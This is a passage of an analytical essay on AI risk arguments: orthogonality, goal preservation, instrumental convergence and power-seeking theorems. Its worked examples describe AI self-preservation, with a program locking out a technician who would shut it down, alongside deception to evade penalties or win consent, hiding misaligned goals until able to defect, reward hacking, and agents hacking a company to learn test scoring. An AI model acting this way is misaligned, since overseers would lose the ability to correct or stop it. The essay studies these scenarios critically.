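The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant machine couldn't decide that there were better things to do than make paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something else all along, such as making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

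Müller and Cannon's objection is strongest for trained systems. A machine programmed to maximise paperclips has a definite standard for judging a new goal, but a trained system may have several vague and conflicting goals, as people do. Thinking about these goals could change which ones it pursues. Häggström himself suggests that people are flexible partly because they don't know what their final goals are, or whether they have any.

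Even so, a machine that revises its goals won't necessarily improve them. Häggström describes three possibilities, following a suggestion from Armstrong. Reflection might leave almost any starting goal unchanged, lead every machine to the same goal, or lead to one of a limited number of goals depending on the starting point. In the last case, developers would need to find out which starting points led to good goals. A machine with muddled goals would give them less control over the result than one that kept the goal they gave it.

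### When a system gains by changing its goal

Goal preservation has exceptions, because giving up a goal can sometimes be the best way to achieve it. Bostrom lists four kinds:

- **Signalling.** Others may refuse to make a deal with an agent they don't trust. If they can inspect its goals, it may gain by adopting the goal of keeping its word.
- **Other people's preferences.** Others may care which goals the agent has, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
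- **Goals about goals.** An agent may want to become compassionate, for instance, and not just to behave as if it were.
- **Storage costs.** If part of a utility function covers situations that will almost certainly never arise, deleting it may save more than it costs.

Häggström gives an example in which a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and reads its code. The kidnapper wants to preserve ecosystems. If the prisoner refuses to adopt this goal, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the prisoner agrees, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The prisoner works out which choice leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal. (Häggström notes that an agent following functional decision theory, a recent and controversial account of rational choice, would apparently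 refuse to give in to this blackmail.)

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases like this to distinguish two versions of the thesis. The *strong* version says that in any environment, more or less any goal is compatible with more or less any level of intelligence. The kidnapping is a counterexample, because a superintelligent paperclip maximiser wouldn't remain one for long in that situation. The *weak* version says only that for more or less every pairing of a goal with a level of intelligence, there is some environment in which the two are compatible, and the kidnapping doesn't refute that.

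The argument that superintelligence is dangerous requires that a superintelligence with a harmful goal could survive in our world. Survival in some imaginary environment isn't enough, but the goal doesn't have to survive in every environment. The environments where it couldn't survive make our world safer only if someone here can read a superintelligence's goals and give it enough reason to change them. People who could do that would already have a good deal of control over it.

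### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Häggström's defence assumes that a machine would judge its future by its present goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. She never fails to do what her goal at the time requires, so on their view she is never instrumentally irrational.

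In a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and must press the button to get one.

The two sides score the future differently. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days, and it is considering whether to switch to the goal of doing nothing after the first day. Scored by its present goal, keeping that goal yields 100 paperclips and switching yields 10. If it scores each day by the goal it will have on that day, it succeeds completely on all ten days either way. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a machine that maximised the second kind of score would switch at once to very easy goals. Southan replied that he and his co-authors don't claim machines would abandon their goals, only that doing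 so wouldn't be instrumentally irrational.

A machine's design is a better guide to what it will do than whether philosophers would call it irrational. A planner that ranks predicted outcomes by its current goal will resist a change to that goal if the change leads to outcomes the current goal ranks lower, provided its predictions include what it would do after the change. A system that plans only one step ahead might not predict those outcomes. Southan found it plausible that developers would build machines that preserve their own goals, but said that this would be a fact about those machines, not about every rational agent. Gallow gives some support for the more general claim in *Instrumental Divergence*, where he finds that even if an agent's desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality makes it somewhat more likely to choose options that preserve them.

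### Considering a moral claim and accepting it

Häggström answers the puzzle about the Go player by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". A thought is *weakly* accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and *strongly* accessible if the machine can also come to believe it. A superintelligence could consider any thought that we can, including thoughts about promises. But greater intelligence can make a thought less strongly accessible. For example, the more someone knows about astronomy, the harder it is to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

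Whether the Go-playing machine would believe that keeping a promise is "better" depends on what "better" means. If it means "leads to more wins", the claim is often false, and the machine will reject it because it is intelligent. If it means something that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, the machine may accept the claim and still not care. In Häggström's example, the machine could easily work out that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments, but its goal is to win at Go, not to obey them.

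This suggests asking three separate questions about each thought:

| Thought | Could the Go player consider it? | Would it believe it? | Would it act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bribe would win this game | Yes | If it is true | Yes |
| Stabbing the opponent would hurt her | Yes | Yes | Only if it affected the result |
| Keeping promises wins more games | Yes | If it is true | Yes |
| Keeping promises is morally right | Yes | If it is true and the machine can find out | Only if moral belief motivates it |

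The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary has a fairly clear basis. However far the Go player widens its frame, it does so to find better ways of winning. For example, it might study promises for years if people refused to play against cheats. This is Häggström's most convincing point, because it explains how a machine could think about everything we think about and still act only to win.

By contrast, *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence, and imagines machines that could object to the goals people assign them. Such machines might be better to live with. But like Anastasi's definition, this one would change what we call a paperclip maximiser without changing what it can do.

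Dung notes that an AI might be able to overpower humanity if it were better than us in a few strategically important domains, even if it weren't a superintelligence. If so, the argument doesn't need a machine that excels at ethics, and all its premises can use the functional definition. Müller and Cannon could still reasonably ask for evidence that instrumental skill can extend from a game board to the whole world, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't provide.

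### Whether moral knowledge would motivate a machine

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act. A man who learns that his train leaves in five minutes will hurry only if he wants to catch it. On this view, a machine could learn every moral truth and do nothing about it. Kant, by contrast, held in Müller and Cannon's account that greater rationality brings both better insight into what is moral and stronger motivation to do it.

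The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates the orthogonality thesis to Hume and concludes that good goals won't emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. But Bostrom says the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine's existing desires might be strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that it has no clear beliefs or desires.

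To rule out a superintelligence with bad goals on moral grounds, Häggström thinks we need three claims, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order" when they hold together in the right way:

- **Moral realism:** some moral claims are objectively true.
- **Moral cognitivism,** in his sense: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which ones.
- **Moral internalism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

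*Against Coercion* (2026) develops the hopeful version of this idea, arguing that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, people and AI have a decent chance of coming to agree about them. A machine that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt the objective values even if its designers didn't want it to.

Many philosophers accept parts of the Tall Order. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the real figure lower. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine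 might be neither.

Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't protect us. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give good moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to follow her advice, because a sincere moral judgement would move her. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalists would conclude that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement. Their view is about what counts as a moral judgement, and doesn't predict what a very intelligent machine would do.

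This reply works against internalism as a claim about concepts, but it doesn't refute Häggström's more demanding version, which says that intelligence brings moral knowledge and that this knowledge leads to action. However, defenders of that version assume the connection between intelligence and good goals that they need to establish.

A moral superintelligence might not spare us either. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom considers what would follow if morality required as much pleasure as possible. A machine that obeyed it might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the machine would use the rest of the accessible universe to produce pleasure.

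Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks we should give it some probability, which lowers the estimated risk without eliminating it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the Tall Order is true and would keep us safe, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if not. The overall risk is then 7%.

### Whether learning ties abilities to goals

In Dung's view, refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a system can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has particular final goals. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests something close to this, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. He points to psychopaths, who have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, a machine that develops high general intelligence might also develop moral sensitivity, and removing that sensitivity might damage its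 other abilities.

In a shorter account of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's historical argument that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But these people had human emotions and upbringings. As with IQ scores, traits that go together in people may not go together in machines.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that classical decision theory assumes intelligence is completely separate from values, and that this isn't true of real minds. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so what it learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that developers will first build an intelligence with no goals and then add whichever one they like. But the needs that shaped a tiger's intelligence didn't make it kind to deer, so even if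 intelligence develops together with some values, we may not share them.

Reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it, provides more direct evidence about machines. Dung observes that developers can train a system to score well on almost any reward function, as long as the rewards aren't too rare. Programs that play video games often find ways to collect points without playing as intended, such as moving in circles forever, and can become superhuman at collecting points that nobody values.

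Dung doesn't claim this settles the matter. A system might be able to learn a video game from almost any reward, but learn the abilities needed for a wide range of complex real-world tasks only from certain kinds. That would restrict the goals of very capable systems, though perhaps not to good ones. He also says it is less clear what would count as the final goal of a system trained in some other way.

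Language models learn from human writing, so they have many chances to learn what people value. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites evidence that these models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, and argues that this makes them less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. It therefore objects to the assumption that a superintelligence would interpret its instructions as crudely as a game-playing program pursues points. This is a fair objection to stories in which a machine destroys the world because it misunderstood a request, but a machine can also understand a request perfectly without having the goal of carrying it out.

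*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also accepts that goals may generalise wrongly to some degree when systems face new situations, and that misaligned goals may be hard to detect. A machine that wanted to disempower people, and knew they would retrain it if they found out, would have a reason to give the same answers to moral questions as a machine that cared about people.

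## Why effective plans for many goals may include harmful steps

A machine's goal may be dangerous even if it has nothing to do with people. According to premise 4, effective plans for many goals include steps that harm people. Someone rejects this premise if they expect a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi to be strange but harmless.

### How a harmless goal can produce a harmful plan

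A planner ranks plans only by how well their predicted outcomes meet its goal. Suppose engineers ask a planner to empty a reservoir as fast as possible. One plan sends the water down a spillway and takes 30 hours, while another floods a campsite but takes only 26. The planner will choose the second plan even if its world model predicts the flood perfectly, because harm to the campers doesn't affect the ranking. It would make the same choice if the second plan were only one minute faster.

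Even an admirable goal can lead to a harmful plan. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, quotes an example from Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives everyone alive several tumours, because the fastest way to find a cure is to test millions of compounds on people.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) aims to show that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) says that a carelessly designed chess robot would try to stop people unplugging it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, all in order to play chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained to his friends why such a robot should try to stay on.

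Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word wrongly suggests an inner urge. People with very different aims fill in tax returns to stay out of trouble, not because they have an urge to do so.

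### The means that many goals share

Bostrom discusses five such means, and gives exceptions to each:

| Means | Why it helps | When it may not be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | A system that is still running can keep working towards its goal | Copies with the same goal can carry on without it |
| Keeping its final goal | Its future self will then pursue what it wants now | Others will reward it for changing |
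| Thinking better and knowing more | Its decisions will be better | It can get reliable advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | It can get more from the same materials and energy | Developing the technology costs more than it saves |
| More resources | Almost any project can use matter, energy and computing power | They are expensive to get, or rivals already hold them |

Even intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

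A system can protect its goal by making copies of itself, especially if the copies are far apart. But according to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a system with many copies will usually still try to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

A modest goal doesn't always limit how many resources a machine will use. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check its count again and again. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and each check halves the remaining chance. The first four checks reduce the chance by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 percentage points. If checking has no downside and the machine has no better use for its resources, it will never stop. But if it counts each check as being as bad as a 0.1-point increase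 in the risk of failure, it will stop after three.

Bostrom expects resources to become very easy to acquire for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. A single spacecraft that could build copies of itself might eventually collect resources from much of the observable universe, so even a slight benefit would justify launching it. He is less sure about a machine that lacks such technology or faces competitors of similar power.

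If designers forbid particular methods, Omohundro expects a capable system to look for ways around the prohibition. For example, a system made averse to changing its own code might build another agent to run the improved code.

### When it pays to prevent an interruption

Suppose a program is restoring a damaged photo archive, and at each step there is a 2% risk that something will stop it for good. It can remove this risk before it starts. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.95, and if it fails, the job is lost. The program's only goal is to finish, so it chooses whichever plan is more likely to get it there:

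| Steps in the job | Chance of finishing if it leaves the risk alone | Chance if it removes the risk first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | Leave it alone |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.95 | Leave it alone |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Remove it |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.95 | Remove it |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.95 | Remove it |

If each step of a job carries a 2% risk of failure, a program that leaves that risk in place has a 0.98^n chance of finishing n steps, which falls as the job gets longer. An attempt to remove the risk has a 5% chance of failing, but the program takes that chance only once, so the attempt makes it more likely to finish any job of three steps or more.

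If the danger is a power cut, the program might switch to a battery, and nobody would mind. But suppose the danger is that a technician will shut the computer down to stop a fault from spreading. The probabilities are the same, so the program again chooses to remove the danger, this time by locking her out.

Designers could penalize the program for locking people out. If finishing the job is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.2, locking the technician out is worth 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. The program will now leave her alone in jobs of up to 14 steps, but lock her out in longer ones. Only a penalty of at least 0.95 would prevent a lockout in jobs of every length. The program might also find a way to avoid the penalty, for example by telling her that the computer is already off.

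A short horizon also helps. If the program chooses actions only to get through the next two steps, it compares 0.96 with 0.95 and leaves her alone, however long the job is. But it would also skip sensible precautions that only help later, so it would be less useful for the long projects that companies want to automate.

Another remedy is to include permission in the goal. Suppose the restored archive is worth nothing if the program locked the technician out without her agreement. Locking her out without her agreement is then never the best plan. In a ten-step job, asking her raises the program's chance of success. If there is a 60% chance that she will agree, its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.82, or about 0.90. But if a misleading explanation would make her 90% likely to agree, giving it would raise the program's chance of success to about 0.94. The goal would therefore also have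 to require that she understood what she was agreeing to.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

The choice in this example depends on the numbers, so the example doesn't show how many goals would favour staying in operation. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer that question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward. It always follows an optimal policy, one that collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards usually counting for less.

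Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room where it can settle in state A or state B. It is so patient that only its final state matters. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four, or two-thirds of the assignments. With nine states in the room instead of two, staying on would be best in nine-tenths.

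When Turner and colleagues say that something is true for "most" reward functions, they mean a count of this kind. They start with any rewards, or any probabilities over possible rewards, and swap them among the states in every possible way. They define the power of a state s as:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

- V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from s.
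- R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. The fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step.
- The average is over the reward functions the agent might have.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, because that is the average reward of the one state it can be in. An agent that can stay in either of two states or move freely between them has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average.

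"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if one state offers at least the same pattern of options as another, it has at least as much power for most reward functions. A similar result holds for actions. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the world that the agent can't reach in any other way. If one part offers at least the same pattern of options as the other, the action leading to it is optimal at least as often. An agent that is switched off has only one option, so in many environments most reward functions favour staying on.

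These theorems are about optimal policies in a simplified world. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend them to systems that have learned imperfectly. They conjecture, but don't prove, that a sufficiently patient agent would tend to take resources from others.

The action that leads to more power is not always the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second action is twice as likely to be optimal. This can happen when gaining power requires a detour. Suppose a traveller can reach any of three towns from a distant crossroads, and can also reach two of them by a direct road. If she wants to visit one of those two, she should take the direct road.

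### Gallow on what is worth pursuing

Something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time he values more than the money. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to gather resources.

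Some people reply that resources would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't say what a superintelligence's costs would be without assuming something about its desires.

He studies an agent whose desires are random and may concern everything that happens, including its own choices. For instance, an agent calculating pi might dislike interrupting its work to take over a power station. He proves that in a one-off choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either.

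He finds that such an agent, besides being biased towards preserving its desires, tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance and actions that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers a different prize on each of ten days and ends when the agent takes one. The first prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being its favourite, so the agent will probably wait.

This resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow argues that a bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival. In his example, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because more of the available plans begin with playing. Killing everyone might also leave a machine with fewer choices, since interacting with people creates new decisions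 for it to make.

Even if there is a bias toward an action, that action may still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

Gallow's results are a good reason not to infer a catastrophe from random desires, but companies don't choose a machine's desires at random, and Gallow accepts that assumption only for the sake of argument. A machine trained to want to finish long jobs, for example, would have a reason to prevent interruptions. Gallow concludes that we need evidence about which desires future systems will have.

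### Thorstad on how far a machine would go

Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. He argues that people who warn of an existential catastrophe need the last claim and that the leading arguments don't establish it. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

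A planner could have such concerns too if its goal included them, but it would matter how much weight they got. Thorstad points out that the goal might give far too little weight to people losing control, or so much weight to something else that this concern no longer made a difference. For example, a machine that valued human control at a trillion and each paperclip at 1 would seem safe until it had a plan to make two trillion extra paperclips by taking control from people.

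He also questions the method of counting reward functions. Suppose we replace the off state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two, Dreamland contains the best final state for eight-tenths of the reward assignments. If real agents behaved like that, we could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if they would regard Dreamland as another way of being off, we can't predict their behaviour by counting states, and the argument that they would avoid shutdown is weaker too. As with optimisation power, the result of the count depends on how we list the outcomes.

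Swapping rewards among states is also a poor guide to what training will produce. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With those values swapped, he would rob her, but he could not easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, more of the possible swaps would lead him to commit a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

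These objections seriously weaken predictions based on counting goals, but they weaken the photo archive example less because it starts with one particular goal. Dreamland wouldn't serve the program's goal, because nobody restores photographs there. Training that isn't random prevents a lockout only if it makes the program care enough about the technician.

Thorstad thinks advanced systems will probably learn such limits. He points out that many examples of training gone wrong involve very simple systems, such as an agent that was rewarded when it saw few dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows the model could recognise the limits of a badly worded goal. It is weaker evidence of what an agent would do during a long task,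 when respecting those limits might mean failing.

### A partial defence of the thesis

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which responds to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to the possible final outcomes. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility, but we know almost nothing about its utility function. The agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes, but we have no reason to expect it to prefer any particular one to another.

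He proves that the agent is more likely to choose one situation over another if the first offers everything the second does and something more. If, whatever the agent wants, the first also lets it do better than anything it could do in the second, the agent is almost certain to choose the first and would accept at least a small risk to get there. With some idealisation, this supports several of Bostrom's examples. A system that stays in operation can still do nothing, and one that gains free information can ignore it, so neither loses any options.

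Most real choices involve giving something up, so we often can't say which option gives more power. Suppose some friends are going to pick one of four restaurants at random. One friend can either strike a restaurant off the list, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance, or raise the chance of one restaurant to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. If she hates one restaurant and likes the rest equally, she should strike it off, which guarantees her a good meal, while raising the chance of one she likes would give her only a 5/6 chance of one. If she likes only one, she should raise its chance, because that gives her a 1/2 chance of a good meal instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know.

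His results are more predictive for an agent that could gain the power to bring about almost any outcome. Such power would be attractive whatever the agent wanted, unless getting it required giving up too much or the agent expected to do very well without it. The thesis is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of the machines that people worry about most. It is less useful for machines in a world of many competing powers, where seeking control would be risky.

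Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, whereas Gallow's may also care about how it reaches them. Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power, in which case we could never be certain that it would seek it. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should think it as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it, so some bias toward seeking power might remain.

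More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. In his example, a group ordering pizza is so polite that everyone would accept anyone's choice of toppings, which gives each person complete power over the order. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and stopped giving way. A machine seeking more power would therefore have a reason to take it from people when its goals conflicted with theirs and they could get in its way.

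### Why the danger may lie in the plan

Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from the plans that would achieve a machine's goals, even if the machine has no wish to harm anyone. His version of the argument doesn't require those goals to be random. In a remark that Gallow quotes, he says an AI would neither hate nor love us, but could use our atoms for something else.

Turner and colleagues mention an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. Such a plan needs huge amounts of energy and material, and nobody must interrupt it. Sparing people is an extra requirement, which the plan could succeed without meeting. The same plan would also kill people if well-meaning engineers carried it out from a printed list of instructions.

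Larger projects have more opportunities to cause harm, so experience with small tasks may be a poor guide to very ambitious ones. Most successful plans, such as those for delivering milk or restoring a photograph, don't hurt anyone, and hurting someone would usually take extra effort. Suppose, though, that a planner ignores harm and each decision in its plan independently has a 99% chance of being harmless. A plan with 20 decisions would be completely harmless 82% of the time, but one with 1,000 decisions would be harmless only about once in 23,000 times. Real decisions aren't independent, and many harms are minor, so these figures can't be used to estimate the chance of extinction.

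The risk also depends on which plans a system considers. If it considers only plans like those people usually write, its choices would tend to reflect some of our restraint. A system that searches much more widely could find faster methods that no decent person would propose.

A machine has an instrumental reason to treat people well while they can still stop it. Bostrom warns against relying on this. His pi-calculating machine might cooperate for years because cooperation led to more digits, then turn against people as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them. Its earlier good behaviour would not have been evidence that it cared about anyone.

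### What a single incident could show

Suppose a developer tests how well its AI agents can hack, and the agents break into an outside company's computers to find out how the test is scored. They would be seeking information, one of the means on Bostrom's list, and could do so without any ill will towards the company.

If the agents could explain why the break-in was wrong, the case would also show that such failures aren't limited to very simple systems.

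To estimate how often such break-ins happen, we would need to know how many similar tests ended without one. A test that called for hacking might also make its agents more willing to break into computers than agents doing other work. And breaking into a company for information is far less extreme than trying to take control of humanity.

The agents' final goal would be uncertain too. They might want to understand the scoring to get a high score, or training might have given them a habit of investigating how they are scored, whether or not it helped. Researchers could test this by telling new agents exactly how the scoring worked. Agents that only wanted a high score would then have much less reason to break in.

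## Whether better choice of actions gives power over people

A machine with a harmful plan is dangerous only if it can carry out the plan while people try to stop it. Premise 2 is that machines can become far better than people at choosing actions, and premise 5 is that a machine with such an advantage would prevail. Many critics accept that machines will become very capable but doubt that this would give machines power over people.

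### Chimpanzees, chess engines and copies

Arguments for premise 5 usually start by comparing people with other animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people decide to do with forests. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) cites Yudkowsky's observation that the human brain is only four times the size of the chimpanzee's. This fairly modest difference in size, together with better "algorithms", seems to have given people far more control than chimpanzees have.

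The comparison shows that a more capable species can end up in control of another without planning to. But a person alone in a forest with no tools has no great advantage over a chimpanzee. People gained their advantage over tens of thousands of years, by cooperating in large groups and passing on what they learned. A machine could skip much of that by reading what we've written, though it would face opponents who can also read, plan and build machines.

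Chess engines are a purer example. Someone who plays Stockfish can't predict which moves will beat her, but she can be confident that she'll lose. People who accept premise 5 make a similar prediction about superintelligence, without claiming to know how it would win. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces. If the engine started without its queen and both rooks, an ordinary club player could beat it.

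Machines also have advantages in speed and numbers. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page on which the nonprofit METR tracks the abilities of leading systems, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Each new surgeon needs years of training, but a company can copy a trained model as easily as any other file. If 1,000 copies worked nonstop at five times human speed, they would do in a week what a person working 40 hours a week would do in about 400 years. However, few projects divide up that neatly, and identical copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

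### Machines that design better machines

I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines design increasingly capable successors, would make these advantages grow. Whether it happens depends on how quickly the design work gets harder. Suppose a machine takes two years to design a successor that works twice as fast. If the next doubling requires the same amount of work, it takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and any number of doublings would take less than four years in total. If each doubling requires twice as much work as the last, every generation takes two years. If each requires three times as much, the generations take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows.

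There is now some evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the team's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

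Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. These were informal self-reports about the newest model, so we can't compare them directly with the change in benchmark scores over a year. But if they are even roughly right, the pace of progress depends on much more than how quickly researchers finish their tasks. People still direct the work. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder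 Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration.

The argument about danger doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because premise 2 would still be true if human engineers took fifty years to build a machine that greatly surpassed us. An explosion would make it harder to respond, because people would have less time to notice what was happening and one developer might get far ahead of the others.

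### Separating good choices from the means to carry them out

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

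If "ability" includes armies, money and legal authority, premise 5 means little more than that the powerful get what they want. McCarthy's definition avoids this by counting only the computational part of the ability. To compare two agents, we can imagine giving both the same information, budget and authority, and ask which would achieve more. Under this definition, premise 5 means that an agent with much better judgement can overcome people who start with far greater means, which could be false.

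Suppose one investor has £1,000 and earns 20% a year, while another has £1 million and earns 5%. The better investor will take 52 years to become the richer one. If she could double her money every year, she would take 11 years. A machine that started with little would similarly need a lot of time or a very large advantage, and people might take away what it had gained before it caught up.

Patel doubts that the skills AI companies are training, such as coding, lead to much power. Physicists don't run the world, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate with you. Trump, for example, is powerful because he heads a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate.

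Yet Patel thinks that having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with success among nations. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink everyone.

This is a good objection to stories in which one brilliant machine talks its way to world domination, but a weaker one to premise 5, because AI systems can exist in large numbers. A commenter on Patel's essay argued that thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue their goals together, and could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. The copies would have to share goals and coordinate well, which the commenter assumes. If automated firms took over most of the economy,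 people might still own them. The danger would then depend on whether the owners could control what the firms did.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. For example, a program that diagnoses illnesses better than any doctor would be highly capable, but it would have almost no power if the hospital didn't allow it to prescribe anything.

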